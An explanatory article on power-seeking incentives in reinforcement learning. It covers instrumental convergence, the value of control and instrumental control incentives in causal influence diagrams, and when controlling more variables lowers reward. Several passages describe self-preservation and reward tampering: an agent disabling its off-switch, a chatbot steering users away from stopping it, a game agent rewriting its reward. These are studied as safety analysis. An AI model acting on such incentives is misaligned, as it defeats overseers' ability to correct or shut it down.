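# Power-seeking and the range of variables a reinforcement learning agent can control

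## Actions, interventions and controllable variables

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to outcomes, such as a point for winning a game or a penalty for flooding a valley. An agent never controls everything that affects its reward. A program that operates a dam, for example, decides how much water to release but has no influence on the rain. The range of variables an agent controls can change, however. A designer can widen it by giving the program another valve, a bank account or access to the internet, and the agent can sometimes change it with the actions it already has. AI safety researchers call an agent's behavior power-seeking when it gains or preserves the agent's ability to shape what happens later.

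The worry that capable agents would seek power by default dates from the late 2000s. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals would still tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, gives the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play while switched off, so if it plans ahead, it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It also has a reason to take extra computing hardware, which would help it play better. Most of this reasoning would also apply to robots with other goals.

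In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can have good reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

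Sceptics replied that the fear of power-seeking AI projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the matter with theorems, using a measure called POWER, which is roughly an agent's average ability to achieve many different goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that no leading defence of the instrumental convergence thesis, including these theorems, establishes a version strong enough to support the conclusion that AI systems would disempower humanity. Judging either side requires an exact account of what an agent can do.

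### States, actions and rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, $s$, and picks an action $a$ from its action space, the set of actions open to it at that moment. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a reward. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule for choosing an action in every state. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so that the value of following a policy from state $s$ is

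$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\,\right],$$

and the optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest value that any policy achieves from there.

An agent controls a dam holding one unit of water, with two days left and no rain expected. Releasing the water today earns a reward of 1. Tomorrow will be hotter, so releasing it then earns 3, or $3\gamma$ after applying the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal policy is to hold the water until tomorrow, and the optimal value is 2.7. With $\gamma$ below one third, it is better to release the water today.

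Real dams also receive rain. In the version that Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, describe, the state consists of the water level $l_t$ and the natural inflow $q_t$. The agent chooses the release $a_t$, and the next day's level is $l_{t+1} = l_t + q_t - a_t$. The level responds to the agent, while the inflow follows the weather whatever the agent does. They define a class of decision processes in which the whole state splits this way, so that the transition probability is a product of two factors:

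$$p(s' \mid s, a) = p^{\diamond}(s'^{\diamond} \mid s^{\diamond}, s^{\bullet}, a)\; p^{\bullet}(s'^{\bullet} \mid s^{\bullet}).$$

The action $a$ appears only in the factor for the controllable part, $s^{\diamond}$. Similarly, a small investor controls the shares and cash in a portfolio but not the share price.

The split between controllable and uncontrollable variables is partly the modeller's choice. A lake with sloping banks has a larger surface when it is full and loses more water to evaporation, so releasing water slightly changes the net inflow. Maran and colleagues assume near-vertical walls to remove this effect. They count a variable as controllable if actions influence it at all. The stricter definition used below requires that the agent can set the variable's value by acting, though in practice control comes in degrees.

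### Causal models and interventions

A Markov decision process has a gap that matters here. It leaves the action blank until the agent fills it in, although in most real settings something else was already setting that variable: a physician, a manager, gravity. A structural causal model includes that default. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define such a model as four things: background variables $U$ that come from outside the model, the variables $V$ inside it, one equation for each variable in $V$, and a probability distribution over $U$. Each equation has the form

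$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i),$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the other variables that feed into $v_i$ (its parents) and $u_i$ for the background variables that do. The causal diagram keeps only the outline of this. It has an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the second's equation, and a two-headed arrow between two variables that share a background cause. A shared cause of that kind is an unobserved confounder.

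Confounders can badly mislead an agent, as in an example from Bareinboim and colleagues. Physicians at a clinic choose between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Patients' ages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are spread evenly, and the physicians give treatment 1 to everyone below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the oldest fifth. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4. Treatment 1 is worse, and patients on it recover only if their age is below, say, 0.2. Privacy rules hide the ages from a learning agent, which sees only treatments and recoveries. In the clinic's records, a quarter of patients on treatment 1 recover and nobody on treatment 0 does, because only the oldest patients get treatment 0. Yet treatment 0 would cure 40 per cent of patients if everyone received it, compared with 20 per cent for treatment 1.

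Those last two figures describe hard interventions. A hard intervention, written $do(X = x)$, replaces a variable's equation with a constant, which cuts the variable off from its usual causes. A soft intervention replaces the equation with a different rule, which can still take other variables as inputs. A policy is a soft intervention because it replaces the rule that set the action with the agent's own rule, $X \leftarrow \pi(S)$, where $S$ is what the agent observes. All the other equations stay the same.

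Papers define soft interventions differently. In *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019), a variable under a soft intervention still depends on all its original causes, so neither soft nor hard interventions are a special case of the other. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) defines a soft intervention more broadly, as any replacement of the variable's rule, and a hard intervention as the special case where the new rule is a constant. The broader definition suits learning agents better, because an agent often cannot see everything that the old rule responded to. An agent that took over prescribing at the clinic could not reproduce the physicians' rule, because that rule depends on the patient's age, which the agent cannot see.

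A description of what an agent can do should include what it observes. The policy scope lists the variables that a policy sets and the observations it uses to set each one. Bareinboim and colleagues give a two-stage medical example. The patient's initial condition $S_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the treatment succeeds exactly when the second-stage decision $X_2$ differs from $S_1$. A policy that can still use $S_1$ at the second stage can always succeed and earn 1, while a policy that uses only the latest observation $S_2$ earns 0.5 on average whatever it does, because in their calculation $S_2$ contains no information about $S_1$. Both policies set the same variables and choose from the same values, so the difference in reward comes from what they observe.

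### What a larger action space can mean

Enlarging an agent's action space can mean giving it more actions to choose from in a given state, letting it set more variables, or letting it reach more futures. These often go together, so they are easy to confuse. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, make a related distinction between an agent's degrees of freedom (the options it chooses among) and its influence (the consequences of the choice). A thermostat has few degrees of freedom, since it can choose only the heater's output. A language model has far more influence when millions of people use it through a public interface than when only its developers do, although it produces text in both cases.

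An agent can also get more actions and gain nothing. If a second button is added to the dam's control panel and wired to the same valve, the agent has three actions instead of two, but it controls the same variable, the water goes to the same places, and the optimal value is still 2.7. Some learning methods account for this. The method in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, groups actions in a graded way by the transitions they cause.

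To count futures one needs a definition of a future, and Turner and colleagues supply one. Fix a starting state and a policy, and add up the expected visits to each state, discounting later ones:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a vector with a 1 in the entry for the state at time $t$ and 0 everywhere else. Two policies that produce the same $\mathbf{f}$ lead to the same future for this purpose, and the agent's options at $s$ are the distinct functions that its policies can produce. In a terminal state, such as having been destroyed, every action leads back to the same state. All policies then produce one and the same function, and no number of extra buttons will add a second.

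The number of futures can also differ when the number of immediate moves is the same. Suppose the agent can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring state that sends it straight back. It has two futures, staying where it is and alternating between the two states. If the agent can also remain in the neighbouring state, it has a third future, although the starting state still offers only two moves.

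Affecting more variables does not necessarily give an agent more options either. Suppose the dam's release button now opened an irrigation gate as well as the main valve. The agent would still have the same number of buttons but would affect two things instead of one. It would lose an option it had before, which was to send water down the river without also watering the fields. If wet fields spoil the harvest, the change would leave the agent worse off.

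### The inclusion principle

The rewired button suggests what to compare: the policies available before and after a change, not the number of buttons or variables. Let $\Pi$ be the old set of policies, $\Pi'$ the new one, and $J(\pi)$ the expected reward of policy $\pi$. Then

$$\Pi \subseteq \Pi' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \max_{\pi \in \Pi'} J(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi).$$

Enlarging the set of policies available to an agent cannot make its best result worse, because the best old policy is still available. We can call this the inclusion principle. Economists also rely on it. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) includes the reverse claim that removing actions lowers an agent's payoff because the agent then optimises over a smaller set. Strictly, the payoff cannot rise, but it stays the same if the removed action duplicates another. The principle also applies to the two-stage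 medical example. A policy with access to the whole history can ignore everything except the latest observation, so this access could not have made the best result worse, and in that example it doubled it.

The principle is mathematically indisputable, but applying it in practice depends on four conditions: the old options remain available, the agent finds the best policy, the reward measures the right thing, and nobody else reacts to the change. When wider control does harm, at least one of these conditions has usually failed.

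The irrigation gate example violated the condition that the agent keep its old options. Taking over prescribing at the clinic would also violate it, unless the agent could still leave the prescription to the physicians. Losing that option would do no harm at the clinic, because the physicians prescribe so badly that even giving every patient treatment 0 is better. The loss can do considerable harm when whoever previously set the variable knew something the agent does not.

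Finding the best policy gets harder as actions multiply. Theorists measure the cost of learning by regret, the total reward that an agent forgoes, compared with an optimal policy, while it learns. For one standard algorithm, Maran and colleagues give a regret bound that grows as

$$H^2\sqrt{SAK} + H^3 S^2 A,$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Double the number of actions by adding duplicate buttons, and the first term, which dominates over many episodes, rises by about 41 per cent while the best attainable reward stays where it was. This is an upper bound, so actual losses may be much smaller. Their own algorithm has a bound in which the number of actions appears only inside logarithms, but it assumes that the agent knows in advance exactly how the controllable part of the environment responds to its actions. So much of the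 price of extra actions seems to be the price of not knowing what they do. The uncontrollable part is cheaper to learn about, since the weather unfolds in front of the agent whichever button it presses.

The reward condition concerns the designer more than the agent. Designers often train an agent on a proxy reward, a score that differs from what they want. If the other conditions hold, adding policies cannot lower the best attainable proxy score, but the inclusion principle does not guarantee that the result will be as good by the standard of what the designer wants.

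Other people's reactions are easy to forget because the formula omits them, treating $J$ as the same function before and after the change. Bostrom makes a parallel point about information: its value is never negative in formal models, but this result depends on idealisations, including that other agents cannot inspect the agent that is learning. Much the same is true of actions. Bostrom notes that an agent might miss out on profitable deals if possible partners cannot trust it to keep its side of the bargain. An agent that visibly gains the ability to cheat may find that nobody will deal with it, even if it would never have cheated.

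## What an agent gains from controlling another variable

By the inclusion principle, gaining control of another variable never lowers the best result an agent can attain, as long as the agent keeps its old options. The principle doesn't determine how large the gain is, and often there is none. A program that runs a lawn sprinkler would do better if it could also decide when it rains, but not if it could also decide whether the morning newspaper arrives.

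Decision analysts, who help people and companies structure hard choices, call the size of this gain the value of control. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) trace the concept to Ross Shachter in 1986 and James Matheson in 1990. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman (2010) described it as the most that a decision maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control an uncertain variable in the best possible way. The concept is hard to define without causality, which decision analysts had long treated as "taboo". Everitt and colleagues use the value of control to predict which parts of the environment a trained system would benefit from influencing.

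### The wizard and the sprinkler

The tool for this is the causal influence diagram, a causal diagram with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for the numbers it tries to maximise (in reinforcement learning, the rewards), and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, marks something the agent observes before choosing. All other arrows run from cause to effect. The decision has no equation until the agent's policy supplies one. Everitt and colleagues assume that the background variables are independent of each other, so a hidden common cause must have its own node.

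In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues use the example of a man deciding whether to water his lawn. Adding numbers to the example shows how value of control works. It rains with probability 1/2. The agent sees a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, notices whether the newspaper has come, and then turns the sprinkler on or leaves it off. Utility is 1 if exactly one of rain and sprinkler waters the grass, and 0 otherwise. The agent does best by running the sprinkler only when the forecast is dry, which gives an average utility of 0.8.

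The value of control of a variable $X$ is the rise in the best attainable expected utility if the agent could also choose the rule by which $X$ behaves:

$$\max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,\mathcal{U}_{g^X}\right] \;-\; \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,\mathcal{U}\,\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is total utility, and the new rule $g^X$ is a soft intervention that may use only the inputs the old rule had. By the inclusion principle, the value of control is never negative.

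| Change | Best policy afterwards | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sprinkler on when the forecast is dry | 0.8 |
| Agent chooses the rule for rain | Rain every day, sprinkler always off | 1 |
| Agent chooses the rule for the forecast | Make the forecast always right, then follow it | 1 |
| Someone fixes the forecast at "dry" | No policy beats guessing | 0.5 |
| Agent chooses the rule for the newspaper | As before | 0.8 |

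Rain and the forecast each have a value of control of 0.2, for different reasons. Rain waters the grass, whereas the forecast matters only because the agent reads it. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) call the first an incentive for direct control and the second an incentive for information. An agent that already controls the rain has no use for a better forecast, so controlling both is still worth only 0.2.

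Fixing the forecast at one value is a hard intervention. Here it leaves the agent 0.3 worse off, because a forecast of "dry" every day gives the agent no information. Shachter and Heckerman call the gain from forcing a variable to take a particular value the value of Do. It cannot exceed the value of control, because a constant is one of the rules the wizard could install. It can be negative because the old rule is no longer available, so the inclusion principle does not apply.

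### Reading the diagram

The diagram alone is enough to determine whether the value of control could be above zero. Everitt and colleagues proved a test for this in 2021, building on their 2019 paper. Calculating the value itself requires all the probabilities.

The test begins by removing every information link that the agent can ignore without loss. The newspaper's link goes, because once the agent has seen the forecast and set the sprinkler, the newspaper carries no further information about the grass. Formally, the link from an observation $X$ to the decision $D$ goes if

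$$X \perp U^D \mid \left(Pa^D \cup \{D\}\right) \setminus \{X\},$$

where $Pa^D$ is everything the agent observes and $U^D$ is the set of utility nodes that its decision can affect. The symbol $\perp$ stands for d-separation, a property of the graph which guarantees that $X$ is uninformative about those utilities to anyone who already knows the variables after the bar.

The last step is to look for a directed path, a chain of arrows all pointing the same way, from the variable to a utility node. A diagram allows a positive value of control exactly when such a path remains after the test. Rain has an arrow straight to the grass, and the forecast has a path through the sprinkler decision. The newspaper has no path left, because its only one ran through the link that the test removed. Shachter showed in 1986 that a variable needs some path to utility, but that condition alone would not rule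 out the newspaper, which has a path in the original diagram.

The test is sound, meaning that a variable $X$ without a surviving path never has a positive value of control. Even after the wizard changes $X$, there is always an optimal policy that ignores the useless observations. Under that policy, changing $X$ can't affect utility, so the policy achieves the same utility with the old rule for $X$ as with the new one. With the old rule, it can't achieve more than the agent's original best.

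The test is also complete, meaning that if a path survives, the agent benefits from controlling $X$ in at least one environment that fits the diagram. If the path avoids the decision, let $X$ be 0 by default, and let each variable along the path copy the one before it, up to utility. Setting $X$ to 1 then raises utility from 0 to 1. If the path runs through the decision, the proof uses $X$ to scale a signal the agent sees. In the simplest case, a hidden variable $S$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the agent sees $X \cdot S$, and utility is $S$ times the agent's decision. When $X$ is 0, the agent sees only zeros and gets an average utility of 0. When $X$ is 1, it sees $S$, copies it, and gets a utility of 1.

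Value of control differs from value of information, which is the gain from observing a variable before deciding, though the two often go together. In a causal diagram, evidence can travel along arrows in both directions, but influence travels only forwards. In an example from Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper, a program recommends how many calories a user should eat, using a step counter as evidence of exercise. Dirty gym clothes would be worth observing because they are also evidence of exercise, but not worth controlling, because dirtying them some other way would not make the user fitter. The skill of the step counter's designer would be worth controlling, because a more skilful designer would have built a more accurate device, but observing it adds nothing if the program already knows how the device works.

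### Control that the agent already has

A variable has positive value of control if an agent would gain from setting it, even if the agent has no way to do so. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns at once, even if it couldn't make that happen. A list of every variable with positive value of control would therefore include some that don't affect how the program plays.

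Everitt and colleagues dealt with this by defining the instrumental control incentive. It exists for a variable when the agent's decision can affect its utility by way of that variable. The definition uses a nested counterfactual, one "what if" inside another. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would have taken if the agent had chosen $d$. Then $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took that value while the agent's actual decision went on acting through every other route. Given observations $pa^D$, there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

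$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid pa^D\right] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,\mathcal{U} \mid pa^D\right]$$

for some alternative decision $d$. Everitt, Fox and colleagues put it more intuitively. Imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one acting only through $X$ and the other acting through everything else. If the copy that acts through $X$ makes a difference to utility, the incentive exists.

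The standard example is a program that recommends posts and earns utility when the user clicks. Posts can attract clicks directly, and they can also change the user's opinions, which affect clicks. If political posts agitate users, and agitated users click on any post 70 per cent of the time while calm users click 50 per cent of the time, the best policy is to show political posts, which earns 0.7. If the program still showed political posts but the user's opinions stayed as an apolitical post would have left them, it would earn only 0.5. Because utility changes with the user's opinions in this way, the program has an instrumental control incentive on them.

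Suppose instead that users click on 70 per cent of political posts and 50 per cent of apolitical ones, whatever their mood. The program still shows the same posts and agitates the same people. But holding their opinions at calm would leave clicks at 0.7, so there is no instrumental control incentive, and the agitation is a side effect. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, introduced the impact incentive to cover such cases. A variable has an impact incentive when every optimal policy moves it by more than some threshold from where a baseline policy would have left it.

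A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. If no path runs from the decision to $X$, the decision can't change $X$, so $X_d$ is just $X$. If no path runs from $X$ to utility, changing $X$ doesn't affect utility. In the recommender's diagram, the clicks and the influenced opinions meet this condition. The user's original opinions and the program's model of them do not, although setting either one directly could increase utility. For an impact incentive, the decision must be able to affect both the variable and utility, but the variable itself need not affect utility.

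Designers can sometimes remove the incentive by changing the objective. For example, they can reward the agent for the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions, which is a path-specific objective.

### When an action reaches a new variable

Even if directly changing a variable would benefit the agent, the variable may fail the test for an instrumental control incentive only because there is no path to it from the agent's decision. A new action can add that path.

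Suppose the sprinkler program gets a cloud-seeding button that always brings rain. The diagram now needs separate nodes for the morning's clouds, which the forecast is based on, and for the rain that falls, because otherwise the decision would influence its own forecast. Before the change, rain had a value of control of 0.2 but no instrumental control incentive, because the agent could not affect it. With the button, the best policy is to seed the clouds every day and leave the sprinkler off, which earns 1. The agent now has an instrumental control incentive on rain. When the forecast is dry and the sprinkler stays off, expected utility would fall from 1 to 0.2 if the rain were what it would have been without seeding. The value of control of rain is now zero, because the agent can already make it rain.

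In this example the button is worth exactly what the wizard would have charged, but that is partly a coincidence. The wizard needs to know whether it will rain to perfect the forecast. An agent that could only edit the forecast's text would not know this, and would learn nothing from reading what it wrote. A real action can also be worth more than the wizard's service. Suppose a lamp turns on or off at random, and utility is 1 if it is on in the dark or off in daylight, and 0 otherwise. Darkness and daylight are equally likely. The lamp has no light sensor, so any new rule for it still gives an expected utility of 0.5, and its value of control is zero. If an agent that can see whether it is dark gets the switch, expected utility rises to 1. The value of a new action therefore depends on the whole policy scope, including what the agent observes when it uses the action.

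An agent can gain from controlling its off-switch without any change to its goal. Suppose it earns 1 for finishing a task and 0 if its overseer switches it off first, which happens 30 per cent of the time. While the agent can't affect the switch, it earns 0.7 on average, so the switch has a value of control of 0.3 but no instrumental control incentive. Then the designers give the agent access to the settings of the computer it runs on, perhaps so that it can install software, and those settings include the switch. If disabling the switch carries no penalty, the best policy disables it and earns 1.

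An agent can affect its off switch, the variable that ends its reward, without acting on any hardware. Carey describes a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after being asked to stop.

Designers may also overlook paths that already exist. Everitt and colleagues (2019) give the example of a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of moves makes the console run arbitrary code. In principle, an agent could use this to rewrite its own reward. A diagram drawn from the rules of the game would have no path from the controller to the reward mechanism. This is a good reason to keep track of value of control even for variables that seem out of reach, since it shows where an unnoticed path would matter.

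*MONA* (2025), a paper on a training method of the same name, uses the path test to show that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent acting over many steps has a control incentive on every later state and reward.

### How strong is the incentive?

An agent will not necessarily use every path it has. Suppose that disabling the off-switch carries a penalty of 0.5. The agent would then get a utility of 0.5 by disabling the switch and 0.7 by leaving it alone, so it leaves it alone. It still has an instrumental control incentive, because disabling the switch without the penalty would raise its utility from 0.7 to 1. The incentive means that the decision could affect utility through the switch, but whether disabling it is worthwhile depends on numbers that the diagram does not contain.

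The value of controlling a variable also depends on probabilities that the diagram doesn't show. If the sprinkler program's forecast is right with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least 1/2, then controlling the rain is worth $1 - q$. That is 0.5 when the forecast is no better than chance and 0 when it is perfect, though the diagram is the same in both cases. So if a variable fails the graphical test, the agent has no incentive to control it, whatever the numbers are, but passing the test shows only that an incentive is possible.

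It is unsettled how often the incentives that a graph permits actually exist. Christopher Meek showed in 1995 that if a graph permits statistical dependence, a related property, almost every assignment of probabilities produces it. The 2019 paper suggests that his result could probably be adapted to incentives, but Carey still listed this as open in 2024. Even if it can be adapted, the result would have limited practical use, because a real incentive can be very small. For example, if a forecast is right 99.9 per cent of the time, control of the rain has a value of only 0.001.

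### What an agent intends

Some researchers have tried to define intention to explain what an agent does, rather than what could matter to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good as the one it chose. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother, so she intends the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would be just as keen on the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

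Leaving out a refinement for random circumstances, the formal version compares the chosen policy $\pi$ with an alternative $\hat{\pi}$. The agent intends the outcomes of a set of variables $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,\mathcal{U}\,\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\,\mathcal{U}_{Y_{\pi}}\right]$$

and no smaller part of $Y$ would do. The right-hand side is what the alternative would earn if $Y$ took the values it takes under $\pi$. The recommender fits neatly. When agitated users click more on everything, apolitical posts shown to users who are already agitated earn 0.7, as much as political ones, so the program intends the agitation. When mood makes no difference they earn only 0.5, and it does not. The definition uses sets because people often have several reasons for acting. Alice might give to charity to help others, to impress her friends and to save tax, when no single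 one of these would have persuaded her.

Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same diagram test as the instrumental control incentive. Any outcome that an agent intends must lie on a path from its decision to its utility. A robot sent to fetch coffee can therefore intend to get the beans, to run the espresso machine and to resist being switched off on the way. Unlike the incentive, intention depends on the policy the agent chose and on what it believes. The agent that leaves its off-switch alone to avoid a penalty of 0.5 has an incentive on the switch, but it intends to avoid the penalty.

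Carey calls this additive intent, because the test is whether a worse policy would do as well as the better one if it were given the outcome. He adds a subtractive version, which tests whether the better policy would fall to the level of the worse one if the outcome were taken away. The subtractive version is closer to the instrumental control incentive, which also starts from the optimal policy and disturbs one variable.

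Beliefs are hard to inspect in a trained network, so Ward and colleagues also propose testing behaviour by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent acts differently. They apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left and the coin is normally at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained only on that layout, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did act differently, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

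The test is less reliable with language models, because adding a sentence to a prompt rarely changes just one thing. A user told OpenAI's GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. The model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it answered the question about aspirin, which suggests that it had been trying to get help to the user. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. It seems more likely that the added sentence made the request look more dangerous.

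There is still no agreed definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that offers its own definition for agents in Markov decision processes, notes that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell". One difficulty is deciding whether an agent must plan to have intentions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn which actions earn reward without modelling the consequences of those actions. It starts from a legal account on which someone acts with intent if they want a result, believe the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This account doesn't require planning, and a reward function might count as a want, but the paper admits that "belief" may be a stretch. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) looks instead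 to the designers, and counts an outcome as intentional if they structured the algorithm as they did in order to cause it.

### Several decisions and several agents

The tests above cover a single decision. They can also cover an entire policy if one treats the choice of policy as one decision, but the diagram then no longer shows which step an incentive belongs to.

An agent's incentives at one step can depend on what it does at another. Carey's example is a combination lock that opens on 9-9. If the agent enters 9 first, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit, but if it enters 8 first, the second digit no longer matters. A single-decision test, which treats every other decision as a chance node, can still rule out an incentive. If the resulting diagram has no suitable path, no policy at the other steps can create the incentive.

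A harder problem is that the answer can depend on how the modeller draws the diagram. Many reinforcement learning agents use Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the future reward as the agent's utility, the next state of the world lies between the decision and the utility, so there can be an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the diagram treats the estimate as the utility, the next state is only a side effect. Carey notes that the physical system is the same in both cases, and that any harmful influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the agent's objective.

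These results, like the inclusion principle, can fail when other agents react. Everitt and colleagues note that extra information can leave an agent worse off if a rival knows the agent has it and becomes more cautious.

Recent work extends the diagrams. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) adapts a test from game theory for whether one decision relies on another. A decision relies on another if changing the policy at the second can change which policy is best at the first. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) allows for several agents and uncertainty about the causal structure. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an automatic procedure for building influence diagrams. The procedure creates a utility node for each variable that has value of its own, with arrows from that variable and its direct effects. This saves work, but the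 modeller must still supply a causal graph and know which variables have value of their own. For an agent that acts on the open internet, the causal graph is probably the hardest part to get right.

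## When intervening on more variables lowers the agent's own reward

The value of control is never negative, because the hypothetical wizard can always leave a variable's old rule in place. A real agent may not be able to do this if its designer requires it to set every variable within its reach. Each time it gains a variable, its own choice replaces the mechanism that used to set that variable. If the old mechanism responded to something the agent can't see, the agent can end up with less reward than before, however long it trains.

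Most work on this concerns bandits, learning problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees how much reward it brings. Lee and Bareinboim, in *Structural Causal Bandits* (2018), studied bandits whose options are hard interventions on sets of variables in a causal diagram. They showed that an agent that always sets every variable it can may never find the best option, and they gave a method for finding the sets worth trying.

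### One variable too many

The simplest example, from Bareinboim and colleagues, has two variables that the agent can set, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a reward $Y$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow U_1, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow X_1 \oplus U_2, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_2 \oplus U_2.$$

$U_1$ and $U_2$ are fair coin tosses that the agent can't see. The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.

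These are also the equations of a simple cipher. $X_1$ is a one-bit message, $U_2$ is the secret key, $X_2$ is the encrypted message, and $Y$ is what the recipient reads after decrypting it. Applying the key twice cancels it out, so $Y$ always equals $X_1$. An agent that wants the recipient to read 1 should write 1 as the message and let the encryption run. If it writes the encrypted message itself, without knowing the key, the recipient reads 1 only half the time:

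$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = 1)] = \mathbb{E}[(1 \oplus U_2) \oplus U_2] = 1,$$

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1, X_2 = x_2)] = \mathbb{E}[x_2 \oplus U_2] = 0.5.$$

An agent that controls $X_1$ loses half its expected reward if it has to set $X_2$ as well. More practice doesn't help, because all four combinations of values give an expected reward of 0.5. After 10,000 rounds, the agent will have earned about 5,000 less than one that set only $X_1$. Under its natural equation, $X_2$ carries information about the key that decryption needs. A hard intervention removes that information by cutting $X_2$ off from the key.

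Setting $X_2$ is sometimes the better choice. Bareinboim and colleagues change only the last equation, to $Y \leftarrow X_2 + U_2$, so that the reward can now reach 2. Setting $X_1$ then only determines whether $X_2$ equals the hidden coin toss or its opposite, and the average reward is 1 either way. Setting $X_2$ to 1 makes the reward 1 plus the coin toss, which averages 1.5.

| Intervention | Expected reward if $Y \leftarrow X_2 \oplus U_2$ | Expected reward if $Y \leftarrow X_2 + U_2$ |
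|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 |
| Set $X_1$ to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $X_2$ to 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Set both to 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The two environments have the same causal diagram, in which $X_1$ points to $X_2$, $X_2$ points to $Y$, and a two-headed arrow joins $X_2$ and $Y$ because they share the unobserved confounder $U_2$. The agent therefore can't tell from the diagram which variable to set and has to experiment, though it can use the diagram to rule out some experiments in advance.

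### Which sets are worth trying

A set of variables is a minimal intervention set if no smaller subset of it gives the same expected reward in every environment that fits the diagram. This holds when each member still has a directed path to the reward after all the arrows into the set's members are cut. In the cipher's diagram, $\{X_1, X_2\}$ is not minimal, because $X_1$ can't affect the reward once the agent has fixed $X_2$. The minimal sets are $\{X_1\}$, $\{X_2\}$ and the empty set, which means not intervening.

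A possibly-optimal minimal intervention set has to pass a further test. In at least one environment that fits the diagram, its best setting must beat the best setting of every other minimal set. $\{X_1\}$ passes because of the cipher, and $\{X_2\}$ passes because of the version with addition. The empty set fails. If nobody intervenes, $X_1$ takes each of its values some of the time, and the expected reward is an average over them:

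$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \sum_{x_1} P(x_1)\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(x_1)] \;\le\; \max_{x_1} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(x_1)].$$

An average can't exceed its largest term, so setting $X_1$ to its best value is always at least as good as doing nothing.

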